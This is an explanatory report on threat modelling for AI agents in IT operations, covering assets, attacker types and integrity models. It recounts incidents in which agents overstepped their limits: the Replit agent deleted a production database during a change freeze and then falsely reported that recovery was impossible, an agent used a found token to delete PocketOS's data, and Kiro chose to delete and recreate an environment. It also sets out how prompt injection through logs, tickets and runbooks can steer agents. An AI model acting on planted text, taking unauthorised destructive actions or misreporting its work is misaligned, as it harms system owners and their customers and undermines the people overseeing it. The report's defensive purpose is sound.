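# Threat modelling for AI agents in IT operations: assets, attackers and trust boundaries

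## How AI agents run IT operations, and what a threat model contains

IT operations is the work of keeping an organisation's computer systems running. Operations staff release new versions of software, watch for faults and repair what breaks. Faults can happen at any hour, so engineers take turns being on call. A phone alarm alerts the engineer on shift, who has to find out what went wrong and stop the damage. Large technology companies call this discipline site reliability engineering (SRE), and the use of artificial intelligence in it is called AIOps.

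Operations agents now do part of that work. They are systems built on a language model that use tools to investigate faults and may propose or make changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agentic" for systems that keep state between steps, choose their own tools and carry out multi-step plans, possibly with a person approving some of the steps. An ordinary automation script runs the same action every time, whereas an agent can vary its response. Microsoft explains that its own product may respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and extra servers the next, depending on what its investigation finds. This flexibility makes agents appealing, but it also means that whatever an agent reads can change what it does.

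### An incident at a checkout

At 14:00 an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service, the program that takes a customer's basket and payment. At 14:20 its pages slow from half a second to eight seconds, and some customers give up. Monitoring software sends an alert, and the shop's operations agent starts work, with an engineer on call. The agent reads a ticket from a customer who could not pay, a dashboard of response times, the service's logs, and the runbook for a slow checkout. It also has three write tools, meaning tools that can change a system. They let it restart services, roll back the release (put the previous version back) and edit configuration.

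Suppose the new release opens connections to the database and fails to close them, so after 20 minutes none are left and every order waits in a queue. Rolling back the release fixes the fault. A restart frees the connections, but they run out again after another 20 minutes. Raising the connection limit in the configuration also delays the failure, and it puts more load on a database that other services share. The job is hard partly because all three actions would improve the response-time chart almost at once.

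The case is ordinary. Bilal and colleagues build their survey around nearly the same one, a service that misses its speed target after a routine deployment. The cloud company AWS has published a walk-through in which its agent starts from an alarm about server errors, tests hypotheses one at a time, and finds that a recent code deployment has pushed a database past its write limit. Less than five minutes after the alarm, the agent posts the offending code change to the team's chat with two possible fixes, more capacity or a rollback.

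### What the agent reads, and who wrote it

Any record that the agent reads in its work is an operational artefact. The shop has these:

| Artefact | What it is | Who normally writes it | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | A record of a problem or request that stays open until someone resolves it | Customers, staff or monitoring software | A customer reports that payment hangs |
| Alert | An automatic notice that a measurement looks wrong | Monitoring software, under rules that engineers set | Checkout response time is over its limit |
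| Log | A text record of single events, such as errors | The running program | Orders time out while waiting for a database connection |
| Metric | A number followed over time | The running program or its server | Open database connections climb from 14:00 |
| Trace | The path of one request through several services | The services it passes through | A slow order spends most of its time waiting for the database |
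| Dashboard | A page of charts | Engineers choose the charts, and software fills them in | Response times, with a mark at the release |
| Runbook | A written procedure for a known kind of fault | Engineers who have met the fault before | Checks and fixes for a slow checkout |
| Postmortem | An account of a past incident and its causes | The staff who handled it | A similar slowdown last year |

Logs, metrics and traces together make up telemetry, the data that running systems emit about themselves.

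The third column is less tidy in practice. A program writes the log line, but the line often includes something a user typed or sent, so an outsider can get words into telemetry without logging in. Runbooks have a similar problem. Microsoft tells customers to add their existing runbooks, from a wiki or team documents, as files to the agent's knowledge base. Anyone who could edit the wiki page before that import could have influenced the agent's procedures.

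### The work cycle

Operations agents use different models and tools, but *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) reduces their work to a cycle of three steps.

The first is activation, when an outside signal starts the agent. The signal can come from a fixed rule (their example is an unusual number of password resets), an anomaly detector, a ticketing system or a message in a chat channel. At the shop, it is the response-time alert. The signal's content becomes the agent's first input, so anyone who can set off an alert or file a ticket can influence when the agent runs and where it looks first.

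The agent then analyses the problem over many rounds, each time querying the monitoring systems, reading the result and picking the next query. It typically has special-purpose functions for fetching telemetry and often a shell, a command line for inspecting the system and acting on it. The shop's agent lists recent changes and finds the 14:00 release. It checks the dashboard and sees that response times rose afterwards, searches the logs around 14:20 and finds the timeouts, then compares these with the runbook. Since each answer shapes the next query, a wrong turn early on can ruin the whole investigation.

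The cycle ends when the agent submits a solution, which is a diagnosis with a proposed fix, to a person or another agent that applies it. AWS describes a chain in which one agent's mitigation plan becomes the prompt for a coding agent. The coding agent edits the program or the infrastructure template and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review. A developer approves it and the deployment pipeline deploys it. Any mistake in the first agent's conclusions therefore reaches the coding agent as part of its instructions.

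### Who carries out the fix

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two modes. With a human in the loop, the agent analyses and recommends, and an engineer carries out the fix. In fully autonomous operation, the agent does everything itself.

Commercial products have settled on an arrangement in which a person approves an action and the agent executes it. Microsoft's agent runs in Review mode by default. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that high memory usage is slowing a production service, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards. AWS's agent likewise proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until someone approves. An engineer who carries out a rollback by hand has to look up the release and will probably glance at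 the state of the service, whereas one who presses Approve may have seen only the agent's summary.

Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and routine health checks. It also advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they consistently approve. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but the trial period gives only weak evidence of how the agent would handle an attack, since probably nobody was trying to fool it during those weeks.

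Approval is only half of the matter, because permissions separately determine what the agent can reach. They can be very wide: Microsoft states that its agent can run any action that the Azure cloud's command line offers. Bilal and colleagues put permissions and approvals into one definition. They picture autonomy as a ladder and describe each rung k as

A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k)

where T_k^read is the set of tools with which the agent may only look, T_k^write the set of write tools, and G_k the set of gates. A gate is a check outside the model that every proposed change must pass before it runs, such as a policy rule, a human approval or a trial on a small share of traffic. On the lowest rung T_k^write is empty. The shop's agent has three write tools, so by this definition nobody can say how autonomous it is until the shop has also listed its gates.

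### How far deployment has come

Large companies already use these systems. AWS names United Airlines and Capital One among the customers of its Ops Agent, and says T-Mobile is piloting it. According to AWS, customers in the preview reported repair times up to 75% shorter and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. These are a vendor's figures, and the typical reduction in repair time may be smaller than 75%. A company can also have an operations agent without having bought one. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) points out that the coding agents engineers already use can investigate faults in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers.

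The most detailed account of daily use is *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. It describes an agent that triages the team's alarms, working out whether an alarm is real, what broke and whom it affects. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling midway. Monitoring opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session for it. The agent's diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, with every claim linked to the query behind it. The agent had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity change and left the decision to the on-call engineer, who replied with one sentence.

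The Kiro agent works from 107 playbooks, which are runbooks for an agent. It keeps only their index loaded and opens a full playbook when a ticket matches. It can also search an archive of hundreds of past investigations. Its access to the team's cloud accounts is read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. Somarouthu cites this figure as a reason the job suits an agent, because reads are safe and reversible and the team can put gates on the other calls.

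The remaining calls, about one in 32, are writes. Somarouthu describes writes to tickets, escalations for other teams, documentation that had misled the agent, and drafts of new playbooks, which engineers review. None of these writes restarts a server, but a later session or a tired engineer will read them and act on them, so even a small share of writes can have considerable influence.

Other teams set different limits on what their agents may do alone. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert to an open pull request without routine human help. LegalZoom keeps its incident agent read-only by default when it runs fully autonomously, partly because of an earlier failure that involved no attacker. During one incident, each restart began a new investigation with no knowledge of the previous ones, and the agent posted several conflicting resolutions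 and opened duplicate pull requests.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, recounts failures from his on-call work with the company's model, Claude, but rates it as superhuman at observing. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a burst of server errors that he would have filed as a bug. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending such requests, then found some 4,000 accounts created in the same pattern, and identified the activity as fraud.

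Claude is less reliable at explaining what it observes. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of partly processed prompts, they have to process those prompts again, and the charts show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Palcuie says, Claude concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He says a written note fixes that one case, but the model still confuses correlation with causation in others. He finds its draft postmortems similarly hasty, because they settle on a single root cause when several things contributed. Newer models may do better, but this weakness is a security risk in a system that reads evidence from outsiders, because an attacker could cause a wrong diagnosis just by creating a misleading coincidence.

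Consistent with these accounts, Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence as agents get closer to changing configuration. Businesses seem to have reached a similar view. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most still have a person review an agent's critical decisions. The product he covers, AWS Greenlight, is meant to let businesses relax that review by proving mathematically that an agent will stay within its owner's rules. Such a proof would be useful, but an agent can still make mistakes within those rules. For example, if the shop's agent is allowed to roll back releases, it could roll back the wrong one.

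### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to interact with the model directly, because they can put the text in a web page or database that the model later reads. Slides from a 2026 SRE conference hosted by USENIX describe an example in which an attacker gets an application to write a command into its log. When the agent later reads the log to investigate an incident, it carries out the command and leaks secret keys.

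Planted text can also do harm without containing commands. An attacker might plant a log entry suggesting that the new version is incompatible with the database and that an older database version solves the problem. This is misleading evidence, content that points to a plausible but wrong cause or fix. An agent that accepts it is still doing the task its owner gave it, but does it badly.

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the operator's billing records were in the same directory. When a user asked the compiler to send its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the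 billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's.

The shop's agent fits the description well because it reads customers' tickets and can restart the checkout service, which customers cannot do. Its authority may also grow during an incident. When Microsoft's agent lacks a permission it needs, it requests temporary access to act on the user's behalf, and an engineer who agrees lets it use their own permissions. Removing authority limits the damage even when prompt injection succeeds. An agent without write tools that follows a planted instruction can still mislead the staff and perhaps leak what it has read, but it cannot roll anything back.

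### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of how someone could deliberately harm a system and what its owner will do about it. The practice comes from software security. In 1999, Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg circulated a memo that sorted threats to the company's products into six kinds: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The initials spell STRIDE, and engineers still go through the list, usually with a diagram of how data moves through the system.

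Threat modelling methods vary, but the same parts recur. Assets are what the owner wants to protect. For an operations agent, these are operational truth, change integrity and workflow availability, which roughly mean a correct picture of the system, correct changes to it, and the staff's ability to keep working. The model also describes what each attacker wants, knows and can do. Entry points are the places where an attacker's data can get in. At the shop, they include the ticket form, any web request that leaves a line in a log, and the wiki that holds the runbooks. Trust boundaries are the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The customer's ticket crosses one on its way to the agent, and the agent's proposed rollback crosses another on its way to the live service. These boundaries show where to put countermeasures, which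 prevent an attack, reveal it or limit its damage.

Writing down a threat model lets other people check its assumptions. Pasquini and colleagues set one out for attacks through telemetry. Their attacker has no privileged access and does not know which model or agent the target uses, or whether a person reviews the fixes. The attacker sends only requests that the public interface accepts, and wants the agent to choose a remedy that weakens the system, such as installing a software version with a known vulnerability. In their main case, the defender does not know about such attacks; in a second case, the defender has installed existing filters against prompt injection. The target must use an operations agent, have a public interface, and have at least one piece of telemetry containing information that came in through that interface. An online shop meets these conditions if it uses such an agent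 and logs its customers' failed requests.

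## What must be protected: operational truth, change integrity and workflow availability

The shop's operations agent can misread the fault, change the wrong thing, or get in the way of the people repairing it. Bilal and colleagues name the asset that each failure threatens: operational truth, change integrity and workflow availability. They warn that a wrong configuration in network operations can cause a wide outage. In AIOps, they think the agent more often does less visible harm by speeding up a bad fix, or by delaying a good one when it repeatedly refuses to act or misjudges the kind of problem.

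### Operational truth

Operational truth is an accurate account of what is happening in the system, as held by the agent and the staff. Suppose the shop's checkout service can hold at most 100 database connections and the new release leaks five a minute, so that they run out at 14:20. The agent blames a rush of customers and restarts the service at 14:30. This frees the connections and response times recover, so the agent and the engineer agree that the incident is over, although the release is still leaking connections. The engineer has no reason to doubt the diagnosis until the pages hang again at 14:50. If the agent had tripled the connection limit instead, checkout would have kept going until about 15:10, and the fault would have stayed hidden for longer.

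A false account can outlast the incident. If the postmortem wrongly blames a rush of customers, the error may remain in the record for months, until the next engineer or agent investigating a leak reads it. Something similar happened at Amazon without an attacker. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that one of its recent shop outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But the company calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user's error spread further than it should have.

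The best evidence for an account comes from sources with different writers. Operators can check the service's logs against the database's own count of connections, and the deployment system records the time of the release. Agreement among these sources is not proof, since, as Bilal and colleagues point out, correlated sensors can agree and be wrong. A prediction that could fail is probably better evidence than agreement. If the release is leaking connections, the count will climb by about five a minute after a restart, however few people are shopping, whereas if customers are the cause, it will follow the number of orders.

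### Change integrity

Change integrity means that only intended and authorised changes reach the system, and that the record of what changed, where and why is correct. Suppose the engineer approves a rollback of checkout, but the agent's command restores a version from two releases ago, which lacks a security fix. Response times recover, so nobody looks further. The team may find out at the next release, or when someone exploits the vulnerability. An unrecorded edit to the connection limit can go unnoticed for just as long, and the next engineer to investigate a slow database will start with a wrong idea of its settings.

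To show that change integrity holds, an organisation has to compare what is running with what people approved. Every version and setting should match an entry in the change record, and every entry should name an approver and a reason. The comparison must use the live system, because the agent's report of its own change also needs checking.

A change can be unjustified even when its authorisation is genuine and all the records agree. For example, the agent's summary may identify the wrong release as the cause of a problem, leading the engineer to approve a pointless rollback. Change integrity therefore depends on operational truth, and checking signatures cannot remove that dependency.

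### Workflow availability

Workflow availability is the ability of on-call staff and their tools to keep diagnosing and acting. The shop loses it if the agent floods the incident channel with conflicting findings, as LegalZoom's agent did, or stalls while the engineer waits for a diagnosis. People notice a flood immediately, but a stall is harder to recognise because an agent on its fortieth query looks much like one about to succeed. An engineer who usually gets an answer in 15 minutes may wait for 30. If alerts stop altogether, customers will probably notice a fault before the on-call staff do.

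The most direct evidence here comes from a drill in which an engineer switches the agent off, finds the bad release and rolls it back on a test copy within a set time. A scheduled test alert shows whether alerts reach the engineer's phone. Bilal and colleagues also suggest checking that, at handover, a second engineer can recover the current hypothesis, the actions taken so far and the safe next step. They recommend regular manual exercises in case delegation weakens staff's skills, although they found no long-term study of people who use such agents.

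### Secrets, credentials and the audit trail

Bilal and colleagues conclude that in operations, integrity failures often matter more than confidentiality failures, since an agent that bases every step on evidence still acts wrongly when the evidence is false. For example, a false log can make the agent roll back a healthy release, while a leaked log can hurt customers but doesn't make the agent do anything.

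Biba (1977) made this argument in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, written for the US Air Force, using the example of a database of roads between American states. Many harmless programs use the database, so everyone should be able to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics depends on it in an emergency. Similarly, a competitor would learn little from the shop's runbook for a slow checkout, but someone who could edit it might influence every later repair.

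This ordering has exceptions. A hospital's logs may hold patients' names, and nobody can undo a leak. Operational data also contains customer identifiers, network layouts and traffic patterns. Bilal and colleagues warn that rare events can link even anonymised telemetry to particular people or systems. They want owners to remove secrets before the model reads the data, because filtering the model's output is too late.

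Credentials also need protection, because whoever holds one can make changes. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent had found a token, a string that proves a program's permissions, on a developer's machine. Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, and has since added the same delay to the programming interface. The token gave the agent authority that nobody had meant to give it, so listing the tools its owner had chosen for it would not have revealed the danger.

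The audit trail is the record that lets the owner reconstruct all this afterwards. Bilal and colleagues set a minimum:

- the version of the policy in force
- the evidence the agent retrieved, with its provenance
- every tool call, with its arguments and output
- the changes proposed and the changes executed
- the results of the checks that allowed them

They also need protection against tampering, since a record that the agent or an intruder can edit proves little. A written summary cannot replace them. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, recounts press reports that an internal Amazon document initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss it. Amazon disputes that AI played that role. Records of the individual tool calls could help settle the question.

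### How one loss causes the next

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing all three assets in turn one evening in February 2026. He was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a state file recording which ones exist. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had put the new site into the same setup as a platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

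Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as absent and began to create them again. He saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the current state file with it.

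That file described the coursework platform accurately, but the agent was now using it as a list of duplicates. It then proposed deleting everything through Terraform, which it said would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. He had authorised a cleanup, but the command removed the production database, its network and its servers. He found out when he opened the platform and it was down.

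The automatic backups had vanished along with the database, so Grigorev upgraded his support contract to get a quick reply, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself for delegating both the plan and its execution, which removed the last check. The order of events supports him, but it also shows that an approval at the final step was weak protection, because the record that any approval would have relied on was already wrong.

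At the shop, the same sequence could start with a false diagnosis. The agent attributes the problem to heavy demand and raises checkout's connection limit, the shared database slows down, and the stock and delivery services begin to fail. Each sends its own alerts, so the engineer now has three incidents to handle, two of which distract from the release that caused the original problem. An attacker who wanted to delay the repair would only need to cause the false diagnosis.

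### Damage without an attacker at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). During a declared freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The freeze, whatever form it took, did not stop the command from running. Protecting change integrity requires a mechanism that enforces the owner's instructions to a model.

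The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone. According to the software writer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that the company had backups, as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false report, he might have given up on recoverable data, so the report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

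The facts of the second case are disputed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud costs. According to four people cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not asked for the usual second approval.

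Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event was very limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It has since required peer review for production access. It also called the newspaper's report that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

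Amazon is right that the permissions matter, because a narrower role would have limited the damage whatever Kiro concluded. But if the newspaper's sources are correct, the agent also chose a drastic remedy, and Amazon did not explain that choice in its reply. The case also shows why change integrity requires changes to be both intended and authorised. The engineer's role permitted the deletion, but there is no sign that anyone at AWS wanted a long interruption. Single cases like these cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that they do.

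### Finding the assets of a real deployment

The three assets are too general to protect directly. A team needs to know which facts, settings and people they consist of in its own system, and can find out by working from the agent's decisions:

1. List every decision that the agent influences, including small ones such as whether to wake an engineer.
2. For each decision, write down the facts it rests on and where each fact comes from.
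3. List the changes it can cause, using the permissions and credentials the agent can actually reach.
4. Name the people who depend on the result, including those who will read the record later.
5. Rank the decisions by reach (how many services and people a mistake affects) and by reversibility (how long it takes to undo, and whether anyone can).

The result for checkout looks like this:

| Decision | Facts it rests on | What a mistake causes | Who depends on it | Reach | Reversibility |
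|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake an engineer | Response times, failed payments | The fault continues with nobody working on it | Customers, on-call engineer | All of checkout | Lost sales may not return |
| Restart the service | Open connections, orders in progress | A short interruption, then the same fault | Customers who are paying | One service | Over in a minute, apart from interrupted orders |
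| Roll back the release | Release time, previous version, changes to the database's format | An old or incompatible version goes live | Customers, developers | One service | Quick, unless the format has changed |
| Raise the connection limit | The database's capacity, its other users | Overload of the shared database | Everyone who uses the connected services | Several services | The setting is quick to reset, the other services may take longer |
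| Close the incident | Whether the fault has stopped returning | A false postmortem | Future staff and agents | Every later incident of this kind | Easy, once someone notices |

Changing the connection limit ranks first, although editing one number looks like the mildest of the three repairs. A rollback across a database format change ranks second. It affects only one service, but the old version may be unable to read orders saved by the new one. The false postmortem ranks third because it can mislead people for a long time. Failing to wake anyone ranks fourth, provided a separate alarm goes off when payments keep failing. Without that alarm, it belongs near the top. A restart ranks last.

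Based on the ranking, the shop should guard the database's capacity figure, the list of services that share the database and the note on format changes at least as carefully as the response-time chart. Everyone watches the chart, but it can't be used to distinguish between the three repairs.

Reversibility is easy to overestimate, so the team should test it. At PocketOS, the deletion would have been recoverable if made through the dashboard, but the agent used an interface where it took effect immediately. Grigorev's backups disappeared with the database. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control, and a nightly job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works.

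### What Biba's rules prescribe

Biba's report asks how a trusted program can avoid corruption by less trusted data. He gives every subject (an active program) and every object (a store of data) an integrity level. Let I(x) be the level of x. His strict integrity policy has three rules:

- s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o)
- s may change o only if I(o) ≤ I(s)
- s may call on another program t only if I(t) ≤ I(s)

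A program therefore never reads anything less trustworthy than itself and never changes anything more trustworthy. Suppose information passes from object a to object b through a program s. The first rule gives I(s) ≤ I(a) and the second gives I(b) ≤ I(s), so I(b) ≤ I(a). The same holds for a chain of any length, so low-integrity data can never reach a high-integrity object.

If the live checkout service has integrity level 3, internal runbooks level 2 and customers' tickets level 1, an agent at level 3 may roll back the service but may not read the tickets. An agent at level 1 may read everything, but it may not change the service or call a level-3 program to change it. Biba acknowledges that these rules make many objects unreadable.

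He also describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

I_new(s) = min(I(s), I(o))

The shop's agent would start at level 3, open the ticket, drop to level 1 and lose its power to roll back. Biba calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because the only way to recover is to restart the program. Any outsider who can get a line into a log could also trigger this drop in the middle of an incident. Lowering the agent's level therefore protects change integrity but reduces workflow availability.

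The ring policy keeps integrity levels fixed and lets a program read anything, but restricts what it may change. The program must therefore validate what it reads, and Biba expects someone to verify that it does. An operations agent that reads tickets and has write tools in practice works under the ring policy, but nobody can verify a language model in the way Biba had in mind.

### Clark and Wilson's alternative

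David Clark and David Wilson developed a different approach in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), based on how businesses prevent fraud and error in their accounts. They call the data that needs protection constrained data items. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change these items, and each must take them from one valid state to another. Separate integrity verification procedures check that the data is valid, much as an auditor checks the stock against the books.

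The remaining rules require the system to authenticate each user and keep a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. The list must separate duties so that one person cannot complete a sensitive transaction alone, and whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. Every procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

A procedure that accepts untrusted input must either turn it into valid data or reject it, and must be certified to do so for every possible input. This suits operations better than Biba's strict policy because it lets outside information in under controlled conditions. At the shop, the rollback tool could be such a procedure. It would accept only the name of a known service and an earlier approved version, and it would require an engineer's approval. The AWS case also lacks separation of duties if an agent acts with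 its operator's permissions and nobody else approves the change, because the same identity then proposes the change and carries it out.

Neither model fits the language model itself. Biba counts running a program as a form of reading, since the computer reads its instructions. In an ordinary program the owner knows which reads supply instructions and which supply data, but a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Labelling is also a problem, because Biba notes that enforcement must be as fine-grained as the policy, and one log line can mix text from the service with text from a customer. Once the model has read both, nobody can reliably say which shaped its answer, so the cautious choice is to give everything it writes the lowest label. Clark and Wilson's requirement is no easier to meet, because nobody can certify how a model will respond to every possible ticket.

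An owner can still apply the rules around the model, treating its proposals as untrusted input to certified tools. This protects change integrity fairly well but operational truth much less, because a rollback of checkout to the previous version is valid in form whether or not the release caused the fault. The outdated wiki at Amazon is a harder case. If trusted staff wrote the page, it would carry a high integrity level, and an engineer could follow it without breaking any of Biba's rules. Clark and Wilson's verification would catch the error only if someone had written a procedure that compares the wiki with the running system.

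## Who the attackers are and what each can do

Biba's integrity levels reflect how much an organisation trusts whoever writes each record. To set them, the organisation has to know who can write to its tickets, logs and runbooks, and what those people might want.

### Capabilities, goals and surfaces

Bilal and colleagues describe an attacker as a triple:

Θ_adv = (C, G, S)

C is the set of the attacker's capabilities, G is the set of their goals, and S is the set of surfaces, the entry points they can reach.

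They list four common capabilities. An attacker may write text that enters the agent's prompt, such as a ticket about a failed payment. The attacker may add or change documents in the collection that the agent searches, which at the shop includes the checkout runbook. The attacker may get words into telemetry, for instance by entering a nonsense voucher code that the checkout service copies into an error message. Or the attacker may induce unsafe tool use by shaping what the agent sees, for instance by scattering hints that the database is too small until a higher connection limit seems the obvious fix. This last capability overlaps with the others, because the hints still have to arrive through a ticket, a document or telemetry, and differs mostly in how much it depends on the attacker's skill at writing.

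Attackers aim to make the agent take unsafe actions, stall its workflow or steal data. Someone who knows of a security hole in an old version of checkout would want the agent to roll back to that version. An extortionist might plant text that makes the agent refuse to continue whenever it reads the logs, so that checkout stays slow. A thief might want the agent to copy a database password into its reply to a ticket.

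The shop should add concealment to this list. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies language models that read security logs for human analysts. The attacker in the paper wants the model to label a break-in attempt as harmless or leave it out of a summary. Similarly, someone testing stolen cards at the shop would want the agent to attribute the failed payments to a glitch. The agent would change nothing, leak nothing and finish on time, but it would mislead the staff about why the payments failed.

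Writing out the triple shows what the defender can take away from the attacker. For a customer who wants a needless rollback, C is writing ticket text, G is the rollback and S is the ticket form. The defender can't change the goal, but could have a person read each ticket before the agent does.

### Six attackers, ordered by access

Attackers differ most in the access they start with. At the shop, they compare roughly like this:

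| Attacker | Can write | Can only influence | Can observe | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visitor, who can send requests | Form fields, the requested address, the browser's name | Which of these the shop logs, error counts, some alerts | Public pages, error messages, response times | Past log entries, the logging code, internal documents |
| Ticket writer, a customer with an account | The ticket's text | The agent's first hypothesis, when it starts | Replies to their own tickets | Other customers' tickets, runbooks |
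| Key holder, with a key that accepts telemetry | Whole telemetry entries | Charts and alerts that software computes from them | Usually just whether the collector accepted an entry | Entries from other sources, the database's own records |
| Document editor, an employee or contractor | Runbooks, wiki pages, postmortems | Which page the agent retrieves, which fix it proposes | Internal documents, past incidents, probably the agent's reports | Live services and gates |
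| Machine controller, who has broken into one server | Everything that server reports | The overall picture of the service | The server's data, traffic and stored credentials | Other machines' reports |
| Supplier, who controls a tool or an update | The tool's description and results, or the updated program | Every decision that relies on them | What the agent sends to the tool | Other tools, and gates outside the model |

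What each attacker can do depends on the installation. An attacker who controls a server, for example, could do more than the table lists if they stole a password from it. Every attacker in the table can send web requests, but they are otherwise only loosely ordered by what they can do. Someone who controls a checkout server, for instance, may be unable to edit the wiki.

**The web visitor** cannot change how the system produces its logs or alter old entries, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. They can only create new entries by using the site in ways that it might log. Errors are the best opportunity, because developers usually log the input that caused a failure. The visitor controls some parts of a log line more than others. They can request any web address, but the request can only come from a network address they have. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a set of tests for agents that read cloud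 logs, assumes about the same access, since the attacker can be any user whose input makes the application fail.

**The ticket writer** can put whole paragraphs into the text the agent starts from. A customer's text can also reach an agent indirectly. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) traced a customer's note into a failure message from Cypress, a tool that tests websites in a browser, and then into the prompt of an agent that triages failed tests. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, though the barriers around the agent held. Such a customer needs no access to the test system and may not know that it exists.

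**The key holder** exploits the way websites collect error reports from customers' browsers. The browser needs a key to submit a report, so the key is often in the page's code, where anyone can copy it. The key identifies which shop a report belongs to but doesn't verify that the report is true. A key holder can therefore invent a whole entry, whereas a web visitor can only insert a few words into a line that the server composes. The trade press covered this route in June 2026, when *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) described Tenet Security's research on tricking coding agents into running arbitrary code.

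An attacker with a stolen cloud credential has more access but controls less of what the log records. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) consider an intruder with working credentials who touches a decoy, a storage area that no honest user has reason to open. The intruder chooses the file names and the text that identifies their own software, and the cloud provider records both word for word. The provider supplies other fields, such as the credential and the source address. These are harder to fake, but they can still mislead, because a thief who uses an engineer's credential appears in the log as the engineer.

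**The document editor** has an advantage in knowledge. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, counts employees, contractors, vendors and business partners as insiders. Its insiders and outsiders attack in the same way, with messages that hide instructions, but the outsiders know only what is public, for example from the company's website. A contractor at the shop knows what its runbooks look like, what the database is called and which fixes engineers approve quickly. (How a bad document spreads is a matter for the section on runbooks.)

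Insiders may be able to attack by asking the agent directly, without planting anything. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a threat model for agents on Kubernetes, includes a user who is allowed to make requests of the agent and tries to exceed their own authority through it. At the shop, a junior employee who has no permission to restart checkout could ask the agent to do it. If the agent complied, it would be a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

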